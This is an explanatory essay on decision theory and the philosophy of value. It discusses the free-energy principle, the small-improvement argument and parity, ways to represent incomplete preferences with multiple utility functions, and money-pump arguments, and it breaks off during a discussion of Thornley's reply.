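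Friston answers that surprise depends on a creature's model. A dark room makes sensations very uniform, but a creature that expects food, light and company will still find it surprising. Some animals live in caves, and their models suit them to it. He accepts that this makes the principle a tautology and compares it to natural selection, where the fit are those that survive. Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, agrees with much of this but worries that the principle is compatible with too many ways of life.

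Friston is right that the objection misunderstands what he means by surprise. But his answer takes the first horn of Thornton's dilemma, so the principle gives no guidance on what anyone should value. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) also traces the solution to the agent's preferences, and remarks that a bat might well expect to spend a long time in the dark.

The answer also explains little beyond why people would leave the dark room. Suppose your model gives a dark room a probability of 0.1%, your kitchen 2%, and a hundred other scenes just under 1% each. The dark room then has a surprise of 6.9, the kitchen 3.9 and every other scene 4.6. If you only wanted to minimise surprise at each moment, you would leave the dark room for the kitchen and stay there.

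Schwartenbeck and colleagues therefore use a different rule for choosing plans. A good plan makes the whole distribution of outcomes as close as possible to the distribution the agent prefers, and its value is

entropy of the outcomes + expected utility,

with utility again the logarithm of the prior. Staying in the kitchen scores 0 − 3.9 = −3.9, while visiting each scene as often as your model predicts scores 0, the highest possible. Schwartenbeck and colleagues think this explains why people enjoy variety more when they buy chocolate bars than when they buy cars, since the chocolate bars are closer in utility.

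This rule changes which choice is best. Someone who maximised expected utility would have coffee every time. Under the new rule, that scores ln(3/4), or −0.29, while having coffee with a probability of 3/4 scores 0. The rule ranks a mixture of tea and coffee above either drink for certain, so it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

It also gives a meaning to the size of the utilities, which von Neumann and Morgenstern left to convention. If we double yours to 0 and ln 9, the probabilities become 1/10 and 9/10, so you should have tea only one time in ten. Schwartenbeck and colleagues say that the balance between variety and utility depends on how precise the agent's goals are. Someone has to supply a number for that precision too.

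### What is a fact worth?

Friston and others also have an answer to the objection that variety is not the same as curiosity. Lundh reports their reply that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty. They score plans by expected free energy, which accounts for what the agent might observe in future. In the usual form of this measure, a plan scores better both for leading to observations the agent prefers and for reducing uncertainty about what causes its observations.

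There has been some dispute about whether this is enough. Sun and Firestone revived the objection, and Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled optimism* that people are optimistic and leave the dark room because they expect to find something informative and useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be "optimistic" in the same sense, since it also expects to end up where it belongs.

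Expected free energy does put comfort and knowledge on one scale, at an exchange rate we can calculate. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds removes ln 2, or 0.69, of uncertainty. Coffee is worth 1.10 more than tea to you, so you would accept tea instead of coffee to learn the answers to two such questions, but not to one. If we double your utilities, you would need four answers. The rate depends only on the scale of your utilities, not on what the questions are about. If you think there is a 50% chance of a snake under the bed, finding out whether it is there reduces your uncertainty by exactly as much as finding out how a fair coin landed.

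## Are some options neither better, worse nor equal?

Qian's formula and expected free energy both need numbers for how much an agent wants each thing. People may not always be able to supply them, because some of their options may not rank against each other, even as ties. The best-known argument that such options exist uses an example with two careers and a small pay rise.

### Two careers and a pay rise

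The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Raz's example of someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose neither career seems better for this person. If the two were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other, just as you should choose a £10 note plus a penny over a £10 note alone. But adding $1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary improves the legal career without making it seem better than the musical one. So the careers were apparently not equally good to begin with.

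Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument. It has four premises:

1. Neither law nor music is the better career.
2. Law with the extra $1,000 is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra $1,000 is not better than music.
4. Anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other.

If law and music were equally good, then by premises 2 and 4 the better-paid legal career would be better than music, contradicting premise 3. So law is neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good.

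Decision theorists knew of a similar pattern in people's preferences long before Raz. R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Premise 4 follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as". Suppose law and music are equally good. Then better-paid law is at least as good as music, because it is at least as good as law, and law is at least as good as music. If music were also at least as good as better-paid law, then law would be at least as good as better-paid law, which premise 2 rules out. So better-paid law is better than music. Some philosophers doubt that "better" is transitive, but anyone who wants to put all options on one scale has to accept premise 4, because it is true of numbers.

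The argument works only if the pay rise is small. An extra $1 million a year might well make law the better career, so the argument doesn't show that people can't trade music for money.

### A fact we do not know

Regan replied to Raz that we can't be sure of judgements like premises 1 and 3. Suppose law is really worth 70 and music 73. You can compare two legal careers exactly, but you can be wrong by up to 10 when you compare law with music. A pay rise that lifts law to 71 is then an obvious improvement, but you still can't tell whether law is better than music. You are justified only in saying "I don't know which is better", but it is easy to say "neither is better" instead, and the argument depends on that second claim.

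Chang answers that we sometimes do know. If a sharp coffee tastes neither better nor worse to you than a fragrant jasmine tea, and a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee, it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that you might have forgotten the coffee by the time you taste the tea, which he said had happened to him with whiskies. Chang therefore offers another example, in which you look at two dresses side by side.

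This may settle the matter for tastes, but nobody has the same authority over how good a career is. For harder cases, Chang imagines a philosophy department comparing the published work of two candidates, Aye and Bea. The members read everything, consult outside experts, argue at length and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang thinks their research is positive evidence that neither is better, and that if people often reach such conclusions, sceptics should explain why they are so often wrong. One explanation is that the difference between Aye and Bea is too small for even a careful committee to detect, in which case its research would look the same.

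Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular comparison. It uses a series of legal careers that differ only in salary. The best paid are better than a career in music, and the worst paid are worse. She finds it very plausible that one dollar can't turn a legal career from worse than music into better than music. So there must be a salary in between at which law is neither better nor worse. If law and music were equally good at that salary, another 50 cents would make law better and 50 cents less would make it worse. But those two legal careers differ by only a dollar, so law and music can't be equally good at that salary either.

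Anyone who believes in an exact scale will reject the claim that one dollar cannot make the difference. If law and music tie at exactly $93,417, one dollar does make the difference, however absurd that sounds. It also sounds absurd that losing one hair could make someone bald, but people do go bald by losing one hair after another.

Most people choosing a career don't know important facts, such as whether they will like their colleagues. But suppose you could read an accurate biography of yourself in each career and still couldn't rank them. A hedonist could say you had added up the pleasure wrong, but a pluralist who knows how much music, money and friendship each life contains can't point to anything so definite. Ignorance is therefore a natural explanation if you already believe in a scale, but it isn't a reason to start believing in one.

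A more general argument that one option must always be at least as good as the other appeals to language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) among those who argue that, by the logic of words like "taller" and "better", one of any two things they apply to must be at least as tall or as good as the other. If that is right, premises 1 and 3 can't both be true. But it would be surprising if grammar were enough to establish that every pair of careers has a ranking.

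### Incomparable or on a par

Raz thinks the two careers are incomparable. This follows from the small-improvement argument only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two options can compare. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis, and she rejects it.

Very different options can still be comparable. Chang points out that a good romantic relationship probably adds more to your life than your favourite dessert, while the best meal you will ever eat may add more than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. So even if happiness and the pleasure of eating are incomparable in the abstract, we can compare many instances of them.

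Chang uses comparisons like these to argue for parity. Suppose Mozart was neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, nor equally creative. He was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary terrible sculptor, so those two are comparable. Now suppose Talentlessi improves in small steps, each in a single respect, until he is as creative as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no such step could make him incomparable with Mozart if he was comparable before. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and that parity must be a fourth relation, since none of the usual three holds between them.

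Chang admits that a small change can sometimes make incomparable options comparable. Suppose we can't weigh your well-being against mine, and so call one situation better than another only if it is better for at least one of us and worse for neither. In situation A, you have 10 units and I have 9. In situation B, you have 9 and I have 10. A and B are incomparable. But if we give you one more unit in B, we both have 10, and B becomes better than A. Chang therefore limits her principle to comparisons in which we balance one respect against another.

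That limit greatly weakens her argument. Talentlessi may be worse than Mozart in every respect, in which case we can rank Mozart higher without weighing one respect against another. As the sculptors improve, one of them will eventually surpass Mozart in some respect, and Raz can say that incomparability begins with that sculptor.

Chang could start instead with a sculptor who is slightly better than Mozart at one minor thing. But Boot, in *Problems of Incommensurability*, argues that options are hard to compare only when each has a significant advantage. A society with much more liberty is better than one with only trivially more equality, other things being equal. We can likewise rank Mozart above a bad sculptor by ignoring the sculptor's trivial advantages. Michelangelo's advantages are not trivial, so Chang has to assume that we can balance his merits against Mozart's, which Raz has no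 reason to grant.

In Boot's main example, a health service can afford to treat only 500 of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients are seriously ill and would each gain one quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to a year in full health. The other half are less ill and would each gain two. Treating the less ill patients produces 1,000 of these years instead of 500, but the seriously ill patients need treatment more. If you can't decide between the groups, you probably still couldn't if the less ill patients gained 2.1 years each. Boot thinks it is misleading to call the two policies roughly equal or on a par, because that hides the real problem, which is that we have no way to determine how much weight need should get against benefit.

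Parity is also hard to distinguish from incomparability in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, X is better than Y if you are rationally required to prefer X, and the two are on a par if you may rationally prefer either. This gives parity a clear meaning, but Raz already thought that Sartre's pupil could rationally choose either way, and he called such options incomparable.

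### Vague comparisons

"Bald" is vague because some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. Broome thinks that "better" is vague in the same way, and that this explains all the hard cases.

Suppose it is vague which salary would make the legal career exactly as good as the musical one, and any figure from $80,000 to $120,000 is an acceptable way to make it precise. Law at $100,000 is better than music if we set the figure at $90,000 and worse if we set it at $110,000, so neither career is definitely better. A $1,000 raise makes law better than it was, wherever we set the figure, but still not definitely better than music.

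This produces the same pattern as the small-improvement argument, although law and music have a complete ranking wherever we set the figure. Espinoza concludes in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she needs a separate argument to rule vagueness out.

Broome also argues that only vagueness could explain these cases. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is definite that Y is not better than X, but not definite that X is not better than Y, then X is definitely better than Y. The idea is that if X has some claim to be the better option and Y has none, X must be better.

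Suppose Raz is right, and legal careers paying between about $80,000 and $120,000 are definitely neither better than music, nor worse, nor equally good. This range can't have sharp edges, since nobody thinks that law first becomes better than music at exactly $120,001. So at some salary near the top, it must be borderline whether law is better, while music is definitely not better. But the collapsing principle implies that law is then definitely better, so it can't be borderline. Raz's range would therefore have to have sharp edges, and Broome concludes that there is no such range.

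Elson, in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, argues that the principle leads to a contradiction whenever there is a borderline case of anything. For example, suppose you only want tonight's film to be short. Any two short films are then equally good, and so are any two films that aren't short. A 60-minute film is definitely short, a three-hour film definitely isn't, and a 100-minute film is borderline.

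The three-hour film is definitely not better than the 100-minute film, but the 100-minute film might count as better than the three-hour one. The collapsing principle then implies that the 100-minute film is definitely better, which is possible only if it is definitely short. Similarly, the 100-minute film is definitely not better than the 60-minute film, but the 60-minute film might count as better than the 100-minute one. The principle then implies that the 60-minute film is definitely better, which is possible only if the 100-minute film is definitely not short.

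Other critics agree that Broome's argument fails. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) calls the collapsing principle dubious, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) gives a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and incommensurability. In their 2025 survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andersson and Hsieh mention attempts to defend the principle but advise caution about Broome's conclusion.

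 In any case, vagueness could still be the right explanation even if Broome hasn't shown that it is the only possible one.

Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends that view without the collapsing principle. Its main attraction is that it doesn't need a new relation like parity, because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. It also explains why some legal careers seem closer than others to being better than music. Law at $119,000 beats music on 39/40 of the acceptable range of figures, and law at $81,000 on only 1/40. If both were simply incomparable with music, there would be no obvious difference between them. But Hájek and Rabinowicz propose that incommensurability itself comes in degrees, which may also explain the difference.

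Chang argues that some hard comparisons aren't borderline cases of a vague term, because settling them arbitrarily still leaves something to argue about. Suppose Jack has to put Herbert, who is borderline bald, in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald". He may as well flip a coin, and if Jill's coin lands the other way, they have nothing to argue about. But if Jack flips a coin to decide whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, Jill can reasonably object, because they can still argue about which kinds of creativity matter most. Chang thinks the same is true of trivial comparisons, such as which of two china patterns is prettier.

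There does seem to be a difference, but it doesn't clearly favour parity. If Jack and Jill are arguing about how to weigh different kinds of creativity, and there is a correct way to do it, one artist may be more creative after all and they just don't know which. If there is no correct way, Jill can say that Mozart was not more creative, but she could say so whether the two artists were on a par or incomparable.

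Vagueness may also undermine Chang's argument from the series of sculptors running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that it depends on "comparable" being vague. Each small improvement would then seem to make no difference to whether two artists are comparable, just as losing one hair seems to make no difference to whether someone is bald. Chang suggests that comparability is all or nothing and so isn't vague, though she admits that this may not be decisive.

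Vagueness assumes the least of the four explanations. It does not easily explain Chang's point about coin flips, but parity and incomparability depend on us being right that neither option is better, and the evidence for that is weak.

### Friends who are not for sale

Raz has a separate argument, often called constitutive incommensurability, about goods such as friendship. He thinks that part of being a friend is refusing to treat the friendship as something you could exchange for money. On this view, friendship and money are incomparable partly because friends refuse to compare them. If you would drop a friend for £50,000 but not for £40,000, your choice shows that you aren't much of a friend, rather than revealing the price of friendship.

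Chang describes a related view, which goes back to Kant, that some things have dignity and others have a price. If one unit measured the value of both a beach holiday and your child, you should care about the two in the same way, only to different degrees. Most parents would find that a strange description of how they feel.

One reply is that people often trade friendship for money indirectly, much as the parent who moved for work gave up days with the children. Suppose you move for a job that pays an extra £10,000 a year, and you lose 40 evenings a year with your friends. That works out at £250 an evening. But you might well be insulted if a stranger offered you £250 to stay away from your friends tonight.

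Raz can accept that people make both choices, because he objects to the exchange itself, not to every decision that reduces your time with your friends. Moving for work can be compatible with being a good friend, whereas selling your evenings isn't. A defender of the single scale can reply, as in the case of parents and their children, that accepting the stranger's offer brings a further loss, so a person can consistently refuse £250 from the stranger and accept it from an employer.

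Someone might turn down the money by saying they think too highly of their friends to sell them. That sounds more like ranking friendship above money than refusing to compare them. People can also have good reasons not to make a comparison they could make. A teacher may refuse to rank her pupils by how much she likes them, even though she likes some more than others. Raz is probably right that friends don't put a price on each other, but it doesn't follow that friendship and money are incomparable.

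### Room for a single scale

If hard choices are hard only because we are ignorant, a single scale may exist on which law is worth 70 and music 73. Or the options may have a complete ranking that real numbers can't represent, as when research has lexical priority over teaching and both vary continuously.

Vagueness is also compatible with a scale, but only if the scale is indefinite. Each acceptable figure between $80,000 and $120,000 could give a different exchange rate between law and music, and no fact would make one of those rates the correct one. Even Bentham could accept this by holding that the amount of pleasure in an hour of poetry is vague.

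Incomparability rules out a single scale for the options, since a shared unit would make them comparable. They might still share a scale in some narrower respect. For example, we can compare the salaries of a lawyer and a clarinettist even if we can't compare their careers overall.

Parity rules out a single number for each option as well. Giving each option a range of numbers might seem to help, but Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a proof that ranges can't represent parity either. (Some philosophers use sets of rankings instead.)

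It is less clear whether constitutive incommensurability rules out a single scale. If friendship and money are incomparable, they can't share one. But someone who refuses to sell an evening with friends, yet gives one up for work, could still rank every option on one scale. The scale would have to treat selling the evening and working through it as different options, so the evening would have no fixed price.

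## How can value be represented without a single number?

The obvious alternative to a single number is a list of numbers, or vector. The university already has one for each candidate. A's is (62, 4), for an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4, and B's is (40, 7). But we can't rank the candidates without a rule for comparing their vectors, and the rule matters more than how many numbers each vector contains.

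Suppose the rule is to add 5 times the teaching score to the h-index. Each vector then reduces to a single number. A gets 82 and B gets 75, and the committee could throw away the original scores and keep only the totals without changing how it ranks any two candidates. Someone with an h-index of 42 and a teaching score of 8 also gets 82, so the committee has to treat this person as equal to A. The same is true of any fixed formula that turns a vector into one real number. A government that scores its policies on fifty measures and then adds them up using fixed weights still has a single scale.

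### Ahead on every measure

The most cautious rule is dominance, under which one vector is at least as good as another only if it is at least as high in every component. Dominance leaves A and B unranked, and raising A's h-index to 63 improves A but still doesn't make it better than B. Dominance therefore reproduces the pattern of the small-improvement argument without any exchange rate.

Dominance leaves too many options unranked. It can't put A above C, who has an h-index of 2 and a teaching score of 4.5, because C is half a point ahead on teaching. Adding more measures makes this worse. If two options have independent random scores and no ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2 with two measures but only 1/512 with ten. A pluralist who recognised ten values and relied on dominance could rarely rank one option above another.

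### One value first

Lexical priority, by contrast, ranks every pair of options. We can represent each option as a vector, compare vectors by their first component, and use the second only to break ties. No real-valued function can represent this ranking when both components vary continuously.

Hausner uses vectors of utilities to represent preferences over lotteries, for agents who satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity. To compare two lotteries, we average the utilities in each position of the vector separately, then compare the averages in order of priority.

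McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, give examples involving torture and a dollar. Outcomes can be represented by two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. The first is −1 for torture and 0 otherwise, and the second is the number of dollars you gain. Torture plus a dollar is (−1, 1), which is better than torture alone, (−1, 0). But any chance of escaping the torture, however small, raises the expected first number above −1 and so is better than certain torture plus a dollar. The ranking reverses only when the chance of escape is zero.

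The agent's preferences determine how many levels the vector needs. One improvement belongs to a higher level than another if even a tiny chance of the first outweighs near certainty of the second. The numbers on the lower levels mean less than they seem to. For example, we could change the second place for torture from 0 to −500 without changing any preference, because the second place affects preferences only between lotteries with the same chance of torture. So we can't use that number to put a dollar value on how bad torture is.

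We can turn these vectors back into single numbers if we allow numbers outside the reals. Let ε be positive but smaller than every positive fraction. A candidate with research score *x* and teaching score *y* then gets *x* + ε*y*. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* covers utilities of this kind as well as lexical vectors. This is a single scale of a sort, but it makes a poor currency, because no finite amount of teaching can make up for a difference in research.

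Hausner's vectors are no help to someone who can't rank law against music, since they rank everything.

### Several utility functions at once

A multi-utility representation uses a set of utility functions to represent incomplete preferences. One option counts as at least as good as another only if every function in the set assigns the first at least as high a number as the second.

Suppose the committee agrees that a teaching point is worth at least 5 and at most 10 h-index points, but can't be more precise. Two functions are enough:

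| Candidate | h-index | Teaching | h-index + 5 × teaching | h-index + 10 × teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 4 | 82 | 102 |
| A, improved | 63 | 4 | 83 | 103 |
| B | 40 | 7 | 75 | 110 |
| C | 2 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 47 |

A scores higher than B on the first function and lower on the second, so neither ranks above the other. Raising A's h-index to 63 improves A's score on both functions, but A still scores lower than B on the second. Unlike dominance, this method ranks A above C. Dominance is the special case of this method in which the functions are just the h-index and the teaching score.

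Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved that preferences over lotteries have such a representation exactly when they are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and a form of continuity. The proof assumes a technical condition on the set of outcomes, which any finite set meets. One lottery is then at least as good as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function. Dubra and colleagues trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who wrote in 1944 that dropping completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility" but didn't work it out.

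Dubra and colleagues assume, as Debreu did, that preferences carry over to limits. If each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. They can't use von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Take a candidate D with an h-index of 61 and a teaching score of 3, who gets 76 and 91 on the two functions. The improved A is better than A, and A is better than D, so von Neumann and Morgenstern would require some lottery between D and the improved A to be exactly as good as A. The chance of the improved A would have to be 6/7 on the first function and 11/12 on the second, so no single lottery satisfies both.

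More generally, McCarthy and colleagues point out that, given independence, two common continuity conditions together imply that any two options comparable with a third are comparable with each other. A candidate with (65, 7) is better than both A and B, so anyone who leaves A and B unranked has to give up one of these conditions. If we drop completeness and all continuity conditions, we need a set of vectors, each with its own order of priority. For example, a committee could put honesty before everything else and still be undecided about how much teaching is worth among equally honest candidates. McCarthy and colleagues prove that every preorder that satisfies independence has such a representation.

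The functions in the set do not each stand for one of the agent's values. The average of the committee's two functions is the h-index plus 7.5 times teaching. Adding it to the set leaves the committee's preferences unchanged, because a candidate who is ahead when teaching is weighted by 5 and by 10 is also ahead when it is weighted by 7.5. The same is true of every other weight between 5 and 10, so the same preferences can be represented by two functions or by infinitely many, although the committee cares about only two things. A hedonist who could estimate intensities only roughly might also need a large set, despite having only one value.

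If we ignore lotteries, every preorder, however strange, has such a set. For each option Z, the set contains a function that assigns 1 to everything at least as good as Z and 0 to everything else. If X is at least as good as Y, X gets 1 whenever Y does. If X is not at least as good as Y, the function for Y assigns 1 to Y and 0 to X. So we learn no more about what someone values from finding that a set of functions fits their preferences than from finding that a single function does.

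The committee's set of functions also puts an exact boundary between being unranked and being better. If A's h-index were 69, A would still be unranked against B. At 70, A would be better, because A would tie with B on the second function and lead on the first. Broome would doubt that the committee's views are that exact.

One could instead count an option as at least as good as another if *some* function in the set ranks it at least as high. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) discusses both rules for people who are unsure about probabilities, and the same contrast applies to utilities. The "some" rule is complete, because it ranks every pair, but it is not transitive. A ties with B and B ties with the improved A, even though the improved A is better than A.

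### Preferences one may have

Dubra and colleagues use a set of functions to describe one agent's preferences. Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value relations*, defines parity using the set of all rankings that a person may rationally have. X is better than Y if it ranks higher in all of them, and the two are equally good if they tie in all of them. They are on a par if X ranks higher in some and Y ranks higher in others.

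If any rate from 5 to 10 is a reasonable value for a teaching point, then A and B are on a par, and so are B and the improved A. The arithmetic is the same as before, but each committee member may now have complete preferences. One member can prefer A and another B without either making a mistake.

Rabinowicz also allows permissible rankings to have gaps. A person can then have one of four attitudes to options X and Y: preferring X, preferring Y, being indifferent, or having no preference at all. Any combination of these could be permissible as long as at least one is, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations between the two options. X and Y are incomparable if having no preference is the only permissible attitude.

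This distinguishes parity from incomparability, whereas Dubra and colleagues' sets only leave options unranked. But the distinction depends on a difference between preferring an option and merely choosing it, and people's choices may not reveal that difference.

The philosopher Joshua Gert supplied the basic idea of defining value relations by permissible preferences. He gave each option a range of permissible strengths of preference. Rabinowicz thinks ranges are inadequate, and the two versions of A illustrate one difficulty. A's numbers run from 82 to 102, while the improved A's run from 83 to 103. The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from them that the improved A is better at every permissible rate. A set of rankings avoids this difficulty because it compares the two versions at the same rate.

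In *Value Relations Revisited* (2012), Rabinowicz responds to objections by treating a preference as a difference between the degrees to which someone favours two things. This brings his model closer to a set of utility functions, since each permissible state of mind now assigns a degree to every option. Neither version explains why some preferences are permissible and others aren't, so the committee would need other reasons to tell a member why a teaching point can't be worth 4 h-index points.

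### Adding the functions together

Someone at the university might add the two functions to avoid working with both. A then gets 82 + 102 = 184, B gets 75 + 110 = 185, and the improved A gets 83 + 103 = 186. The sum ranks B slightly above A and slightly below the improved A, but the committee has neither preference.

The sum is an example of a Richter–Peleg function, which gives tied options the same number and better options higher numbers. For complete preferences, this is an ordinary utility function. For incomplete preferences, X may have a higher number than Y without being better. Options with equal numbers may be either tied or unranked, as Gorno and Monteiro (2021) explain in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*.

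Even the order of A and B in the sum depends on the unit of each utility function, which is arbitrary. We can double the first function without changing the preferences it represents. The totals are then 266 for A, 260 for B and 269 for the improved A, which puts A ahead of B.

Richter–Peleg functions are still useful for choosing, because the option with the highest number is never worse than another available option. Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a preorder has a Richter–Peleg function, then for each set of available options there is one whose top-scoring options are exactly those that no other available option beats. But the function may have to change with the set. If only A and B are available, it must give them the same number, and if only B and the improved A are available, it must give those two the same number. A single function that did both would give A and the improved A the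 same number, although the improved A is better.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, used one-way functions of this kind for lotteries. According to Gorno and Monteiro, he also claimed that when an agent can choose any mixture of finitely many lotteries, each option that isn't worse than another has the highest expected utility on some such function. Without mixtures, this can fail. The driverless taxi's balanced policy scores 4 for safety and 4 for punctuality, and no weighted average puts it first, although neither of the other policies dominates it. But if the owner can toss a coin between the other two, the toss averages 5 on both scores and dominates the balanced policy.

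Aumann's claim was false as he first stated it. His 1964 correction restored it for preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions, like the committee's, and for preferences that meet a stronger continuity condition.

Some incomplete rankings have no Richter–Peleg function. One example is a ranking of infinite futures that give every generation a level of well-being between 0 and 1. In this ranking, a future is better if it is better for some generation and worse for none, and swapping the levels of two generations makes no difference. Total well-being respects both conditions when there are finitely many generations, but Gorno and Monteiro discuss a 2003 theorem by Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra which implies that no real-valued function respects both for infinite futures.

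A committee that adds up scores can end up with an official preference that none of its members shares, even if it obeys the usual Pareto principle. Under that principle, the committee must rank one candidate at least as high as another whenever all its members do. Suppose every member uses the same two functions, so that nobody ranks A against B. The chair could announce that a teaching point is worth 7.5, which would put B ahead by 92.5 to 92, without violating the principle.

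Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a further principle that rules this out. If no member thinks one option is at least as good as another, the group shouldn't either. They show that, under mild conditions, if all the members have the same set of utility functions, a group that follows both principles must have that set too.

### Starting from trades

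The committee needs some basis for its range of 5 to 10. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) derives the utility functions from comparisons an agent has already made. He treats each comparison as a trade the agent would accept, and allows trades to be added together. A utility function works like a list of prices, and it is admissible if no accepted trade makes a loss at those prices. The approach is "coordinate-free" because we don't need to choose measures such as the h-index in advance.

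Suppose the committee thinks B is at least as good as someone with an h-index of 45 and a teaching score of 6, and that someone with an h-index of 50 and the same teaching score is at least as good as B. The first judgement means it would give up 5 h-index points for a teaching point, and the second means it would give up a teaching point for 10 h-index points. If it would accept the same trades whatever scores it started from, these two judgements determine the whole set of weighted sums that fit, which are those that value a teaching point at between 5 and 10 h-index points.

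The accepted trades, taken together, also explain why A and B are unranked. The committee would give up 15 h-index points to gain three teaching points, but would want 30 to give up three. A has 22 more h-index points than B and three fewer teaching points, and 22 falls between these two amounts. The gap between 15 and 30 resembles the gap between what a guitar costs and what it sells for. If the committee later decides that B is better, a teaching point must be worth more than about 7.3 h-index points, and the set of possible exchange rates shrinks.

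Aryal proves that, for finitely many options, some chain of accepted comparisons ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every admissible function does. With infinitely many options, the match may hold only in the limit. For example, suppose candidates are scored from 0 to 1 on research and teaching, and research has lexical priority, so teaching only breaks ties. The only continuous weighted sums that fit this ordering are multiples of the research score, and they treat (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) as tied, although the better teacher should win.

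Aryal considers only weighted sums of two goods, and just one such function fits complete preferences, apart from the choice of unit. Without this restriction, a complete ranking fixes only the order of the numbers.

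## Is an agent without one scale irrational?

A set of utility functions can describe a committee that leaves A and B unranked, but such preferences may be irrational. The usual argument that they are is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards.

### Trading down

Suppose a law firm has offered you a job at $101,000 a year. You prefer it to the same job at $100,000, but you can't rank either against a place in an orchestra. A trader offers to swap the job for the orchestra place. You don't prefer the job to the orchestra, so it seems you may accept. He then offers to swap the orchestra place for the law job at $100,000. You don't prefer the orchestra to this job either, so it seems you may accept again. If you accept both trades, you end up with a worse job than the one you could have kept by refusing both.

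This couldn't happen if the orchestra place and the $101,000 job were tied, because you would refuse to swap the orchestra place for the job at lower pay. As Gustafsson explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a gap in your preferences matters in practice only because it can remain when one option gets slightly worse.

However, you don't have to make both swaps. You could stop after taking the orchestra place, which leaves the trader with a law job that may be no use to him. Gustafsson calls a money pump "forcing" if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. He accepts that this one isn't forcing and would be a poor way to take people's money, so he builds another.

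### A loss you have to accept

Gustafsson first argues that you shouldn't give up the $101,000 job for the orchestra if you know that the trader will then offer you the $100,000 job:

1. It is irrational to end up knowingly with the $100,000 job when you could have kept the $101,000 one.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
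3. Giving up the orchestra for the $100,000 job isn't irrational. Only the options still open to you matter by then, and you don't prefer the orchestra.
4. So if you make both swaps, the mistake was giving up the $101,000 job.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you actually do later. So giving up the $101,000 job is a mistake even if you then stop at the orchestra.

This precaution protects you from the trader, but it makes a forcing pump possible. Suppose your law job pays $102,000, and you know you will get up to four offers. If you accept one, the offers stop.

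- Offer 1 is the law job at $101,000.
- Offer 2 is the law job at $100,000.
- Offer 3 is the orchestra place.
- Offer 4 is the orchestra place with $1,000 a year less.

You can keep your $102,000 by refusing all four offers. But suppose you reason backwards from the last offer. You can't rank the worse-paid orchestra place against your law job, so you might accept or refuse offer 4. If you refuse offer 3, you could therefore end up with the worse-paid orchestra place, and you can't get anything you prefer to the better-paid one. As a precaution, you should accept offer 3.

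At offer 2, you are therefore in effect choosing between the orchestra and the law job at $100,000, and you might choose either. If you refuse offer 1, you could end up with the law job at $100,000, and you can't end up with anything you prefer to the law job at $101,000. So you should accept offer 1, which costs you $1,000 a year.

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He doesn't think it matters that nobody is likely to make you these offers, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. He also thinks a limited mind can have complete preferences. A calculator can work out sums without storing every answer, and you likewise need only a way to rank two options when you compare them.

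The precaution is hard to accept, though, if you know you would refuse offers 2, 3 and 4, perhaps because you always keep what you have when you don't prefer the alternative. Gustafsson replies that his argument for the precaution doesn't depend on what you expect to do, so it is just as good when you are certain. But then you have to give up $1,000 a year to guard against choices you know you won't make, which looks like a reason to reject one of his premises.

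### Remembering what you turned down

Premise 3 is the obvious one to question. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) argues that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. He suggests that an agent can avoid exploitation by never settling for an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

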